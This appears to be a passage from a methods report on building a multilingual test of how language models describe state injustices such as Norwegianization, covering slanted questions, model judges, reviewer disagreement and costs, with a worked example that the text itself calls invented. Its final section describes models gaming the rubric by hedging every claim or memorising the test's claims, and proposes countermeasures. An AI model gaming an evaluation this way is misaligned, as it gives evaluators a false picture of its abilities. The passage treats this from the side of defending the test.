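The test must penalize exaggeration as heavily as playing down. In HistoricalMisinfo, judges were instructed to penalize only death tolls that were too low. A study of content moderation, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), shows why both kinds of error matter. It tested five systems for detecting harmful messages in eleven languages, and counted both the harmless messages they flagged and the harmful ones they missed. If a tester counts only false alarms, the language a system understands worst can look like the one it treats most fairly, because a system that flags nothing raises no false alarms.

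A history test should publish two error counts, one for answers that understate the record and one for answers that overstate it. An answer would count as an overstatement if it claimed that Canada's truth commission found a breach of the Genocide Convention, or that searchers had dug up 215 bodies at Kamloops.

### Neutral and slanted questions

People who ask about an injustice often already have a view, and their wording shows it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each: emotionally charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and emotionally charged conservative. Under the test's standard, a model may match the user's tone, but its facts and coverage should stay the same. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed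 moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had more effect than charged conservative ones, so a tester who slants questions in only one direction could miss the larger problem.

Because the mild versions revealed little, a history test can manage with three versions as long as the slanted ones are fairly strong. For Norwegianization they might be:

- What was Norwegianization?
- Wasn't Norwegianization just a way of giving poor children in the north a decent education?
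- Why did Norway set out to exterminate the Kvens?

A good answer to the defensive question acknowledges that some officials wanted to help, then describes what happened to the languages. A good answer to the accusing question explains that the state tried to make the Kvens Norwegian but did not set out to kill them. The tester scores all three answers against the same claims. If a model's facts change with the question, it loses marks on each version it got wrong.

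Part of OpenAI's scoring doesn't suit this test. It counts it as a form of bias when a model voices any political opinion as its own, while the rule for moral judgements lets a model state that a policy was wrong. A tester who used OpenAI's whole rubric would mark answers down for the same judgements that this rule credits.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, across nine kinds of task that included essays, stories and jokes. Two of the limits Anthropic lists are that it scored only one reply to each short request and that it mostly covered American politics. Users argue back, so a history test should include some follow-ups, such as "But weren't the children better off?", and score the second reply too.

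### Majority and minority languages

Guey and colleagues recommend testing for consistency across languages as a basic property of any system used for reference or teaching. For the Norwegian report, that means asking each question in Bokmål and Nynorsk (the two written standards of Norwegian), North Sámi, Kven and Finnish. Finnish is included because some members of the Finnish-descended minority regard it as their language.

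It isn't certain how much the language of a question will matter, and a tester can only find out by asking in every language. Cocu and colleagues found that answers in different languages nearly all agreed where historians do, for instance on the Holocaust in Romania, but disagreed on questions tied to a national story. Answers in Hungarian differed sharply from the rest on who had lived in Transylvania. By contrast, *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had models score the historical power of state and society in twelve countries, and translating the instructions hardly changed the scores. But scoring a country on a numerical scale is very different from explaining to someone what happened to her grandmother, and the paper notes that a translated question may still draw on the same mostly English sources.

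Both questions and answers need care in translation. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rightly asked models about the Aegean islands in both Turkish and Greek, but it used translation software for the questions and translated the answers into English for scoring. In a test about the Kvens, translating the answers could replace a carefully chosen name with a different one before marking. People who read the language should mark the original answers.

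For *NorEval*, three native speakers wrote the instructions in Bokmål, and a linguistics student was paid 227 kroner an hour, about $20, to adapt them to Nynorsk. Each task has four to six wordings, and a model's score is its best result on any of them. This is a fair way to measure ability but the wrong way to measure what users get, because they don't know which wording works best. A history test should therefore report the average and worst results across wordings. It should also report the gap between the best and worst language alongside the overall score, as Sabadin and colleagues recommend for moderation systems.

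### What to leave to a model judge

A model judge should mark one claim at a time. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 3,486 decisions about whether an answer met a single criterion. The judges were more accurate when they took criteria separately than when they worked through a whole checklist. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem as specific to marking several criteria together. Asking the judge for its reasons before its verdict also helped. A history test can also make the judge quote the sentence it relied on, similar to the evidence-based scoring in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), so that a person can check the verdict quickly.

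AI judges do badly on hard cases. GPT-4o scored 56% on the difficult part of the test by Pan and colleagues, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best with 85%, but its score is probably too high because agreement between o3 and another model had set the correct answers for that part. Newer judges may well do better.

Pan and colleagues compared four judges with human markers on 506 decisions. The judges were right 96.6% of the time when all four agreed, but when they split, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time. A tester can therefore accept unanimous verdicts, check a sample of them, and send every split to a person.

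Agreement between judges doesn't prove that their judgments are correct. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human markers in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The models may have agreed more often because they were better at the task or because they had learned the same habits from similar text.

There is much less reason to trust a model judge in small languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used a model judge in languages beyond English. Eight never checked the judge against anything, and another built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. One study found that verdicts across 25 languages had a poor average kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another found that GPT-4 tended to give high marks when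 people disagreed, especially in smaller languages. The review recommends human checks in every language a test covers.

Norwegian is in a better position than Kven or North Sámi. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with feedback from another model that writes clumsy Norwegian. In 67.5% of comparisons, native speakers preferred the first model's writing to that of a model trained on machine-translated text. So a model can be a useful judge in a language it writes badly, provided it understands that language. Nobody has shown that current judges understand Kven well enough, and until someone does, people should mark all the answers in Kven and North Sámi.

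### A constructed example

This example is invented, including the country. In 2016 the truth commission of Velland reported on boarding schools for a minority it called the Sorvi, some of whom prefer the name Merrans. In 2024 an archive search found more deaths than the commission had known about.

The tester takes ten claims from the report and asks two models about the schools. Model A's answers match the report on all ten claims. Model B's answers match it on the first six and differ on the last four. The strict judge gives a mark only if the answer matches the report, and deducts for the different name only once, under claim 10.

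| Claim, as the report and Model A put it | Type | Model B | Strict: A | Strict: B | By type: A | By type: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parliament passed the schools law in 1908. | Event | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Pupils had lessons only in the majority language. | Event | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Police fetched children whose parents refused. | Event | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Fire destroyed the school at Harn in 1931. | Event | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
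| 5. The last school closed in 1969. | Event | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. School registers list about 12,000 pupils. | Estimate | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7. School records show 410 deaths. | Estimate | A 2024 archive search found records of 560 deaths. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. The state wronged these people. | Moral judgement | The commission concluded that the state had wronged them. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
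| 9. The policy was a crime against humanity. | Legal label | The commission called it a crime against humanity. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10. The people are the Sorvi. | Name | Merrans | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **10** | **6** | **8** | **10** |

Strict matching puts Model A well ahead, although a user would learn more from Model B. Scoring by type puts Model B ahead. Model A loses a mark for giving a death toll that was right in 2016 but is now too low. It would have kept that mark if it had written that the commission had found 410 deaths by 2016. It loses another mark for stating the label as though a court had ruled on it. It keeps the marks for the moral judgement, which a model may state or attribute, and for the name, since both names are in use.

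The example is contrived, so it can't show how often real models would swap ranks, but it does show how much the total depends on the mix of claims. If the tester added 45 more events and both models got them all right, the scores by type would be 53 and 55 out of 55, and the difference would look trivial. It is better to publish a separate result for each type. Model A would then have full marks for events, the moral judgement and the name, one out of two for estimates, and none for the label, so its developer would know what to fix.

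### Historians and community reviewers

Historians should check the events, estimates and causes against the sources behind the report, and decide when later research has made a claim outdated. Community reviewers should check the names, the answers in their own languages and any summaries of testimony, since they are more likely to notice when a summary distorts what a witness meant. Both groups should review the moral judgements and legal labels. A historian can confirm who called a policy a crime, and a lawyer may have to explain what the term covers, but a community reviewer may be the one who notices that a debate about words has obscured the harm.

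Neither group should have the last word merely because of who they are. Writing the claims together fits this division of work better than the other ways to share power with a community, which range from consultation to a veto.

Reviewers will still disagree, and the usual practice is to take a majority vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) explains the difference between hard and soft labels. If three of five reviewers accept a name and two reject it, a hard label records "accepted", while a soft label records 60% for and 40% against. In their survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that majority votes can hide minority views, and cite a study in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academics. On a panel of three historians and two Kvens, the historians would win any vote that split the two groups.

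Some evidence suggests that keeping the disagreement also preserves information. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers arguments that leave a premise unstated, a model trained on the full spread of annotators' labels found 71% of the implicit cases. A similar model trained on majority votes found 61%. The models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic dialects, reports a more modest result. Training on individual labels had a larger effect on which comments a model and the annotators agreed on than on how closely they agreed overall.

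In the same study, models asked to imitate particular annotators didn't do so reliably. A tester who can't find enough Kven reviewers should therefore not ask a chatbot to answer as one. Xu and Jurgens also caution that belonging to a group doesn't reliably predict how a person will label something.

Some disagreements between graders are misunderstandings. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which doctors judged a medical answer against a single criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of them. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. If historians disagree for similar reasons, a tester could remove some disputes by rewriting vague claims.

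When reviewers disagree, the tester should first check the wording of the claim. If they disagree about evidence, someone should look up the source, because a vote can't establish whether a school closed in 1969. If reviewers understand the claim, accept the same evidence and still disagree, the record should keep each reviewer's mark and reason, and any organisation they represent. The published score then becomes a range. For example, if two of the five reviewers in Velland thought "Merrans" unacceptable, Model B would score 9 to 10. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) similarly allows for questions with more than one correct response and tries to separate that variation from error.

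People also disagree with themselves, and Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time. Having each reviewer mark a few answers twice, some weeks apart, would show how much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from carelessness or changes of mind.

### What it would cost

Twenty questions in three versions and five languages produce 300 answers for each model. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal answers, each expert cost about $1.50 per answer. At that rate, three reviewers would cost $1,350 per model, which seems too low for history. If each answer takes ten minutes to review, the same work would cost $3,000 at the rate the *NorEval* team paid its student, and experienced historians will expect more.

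Model judges can reduce the marking time. If people mark only the 120 answers in North Sámi and Kven, the work falls from 150 hours to 60, plus the time to check samples and split verdicts in the other languages. *Autorubric* (2026), a free software framework for scoring with model judges, makes a separate call for every judge and every criterion. With four judges and ten claims per answer, the remaining 180 answers need 7,200 calls, which don't cost much.

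The larger expense is writing and maintaining the claims. A commission's report can run to several volumes, and no tester will split all of it into claims. A tester could start with fifty and add more as funds allow. The budget should cover community reviewers first, because their associations often run on volunteers and a university can more easily absorb the cost of a historian's time.

### The power to assign types

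The person who assigns the types can strongly affect the result. If the tester in Velland had classified "crime against humanity" as an event, Model A would have gained a mark. A judge might also have treated Model B's attribution as hedging and deducted a mark, which would have left the two models tied at 9.

Reviewers may well disagree about which type a finding belongs to. Borgohain and Mariathas had three leading models classify medical criteria as factual, procedural or normative. One model called 91% of them normative and another 71%, and agreement among the three was only moderate. People who know the subject might agree more often, but nobody has tested whether historians and community reviewers would assign the same types to a commission's findings.

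Two people should separately assign a type to each claim and publish their reasons. Disagreements often arise because a claim contains two statements and needs to be split again. For the disagreements that remain, the tester can calculate the scores under both types and report whether the order of the models changes. Critics can then see exactly which decision to dispute. Strict matching makes this harder because it treats every sentence as the same type without stating that assumption.

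### Models trained to the test

Chen and colleagues describe how developers increasingly use rubrics to train models as well as to test them, and OpenAI built its bias test for both purposes. A developer could do the same with a history test. This would be acceptable because, if the training works as intended, models will date their estimates and name the source of a legal label.

A model may learn to imitate a good answer by putting "according to the commission" before every statement, or by memorising the fifty claims without learning the rest of the report. The rule for events partly discourages the first, because a model loses marks for hedging well-documented facts. To limit memorising, the tester can keep some of the questions private and replace them regularly, while giving access to the communities concerned and to outside researchers who agree not to publish them.

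A stronger check is to test the model on a country that the developer didn't prepare for. A model that has learned to handle the Norwegian report well should also do well on Finland's, which covers some of the same people and came out two and a half years later. If its score is far lower on the Finnish report, it has learned the answers for Norway but not much about how to describe an injustice.
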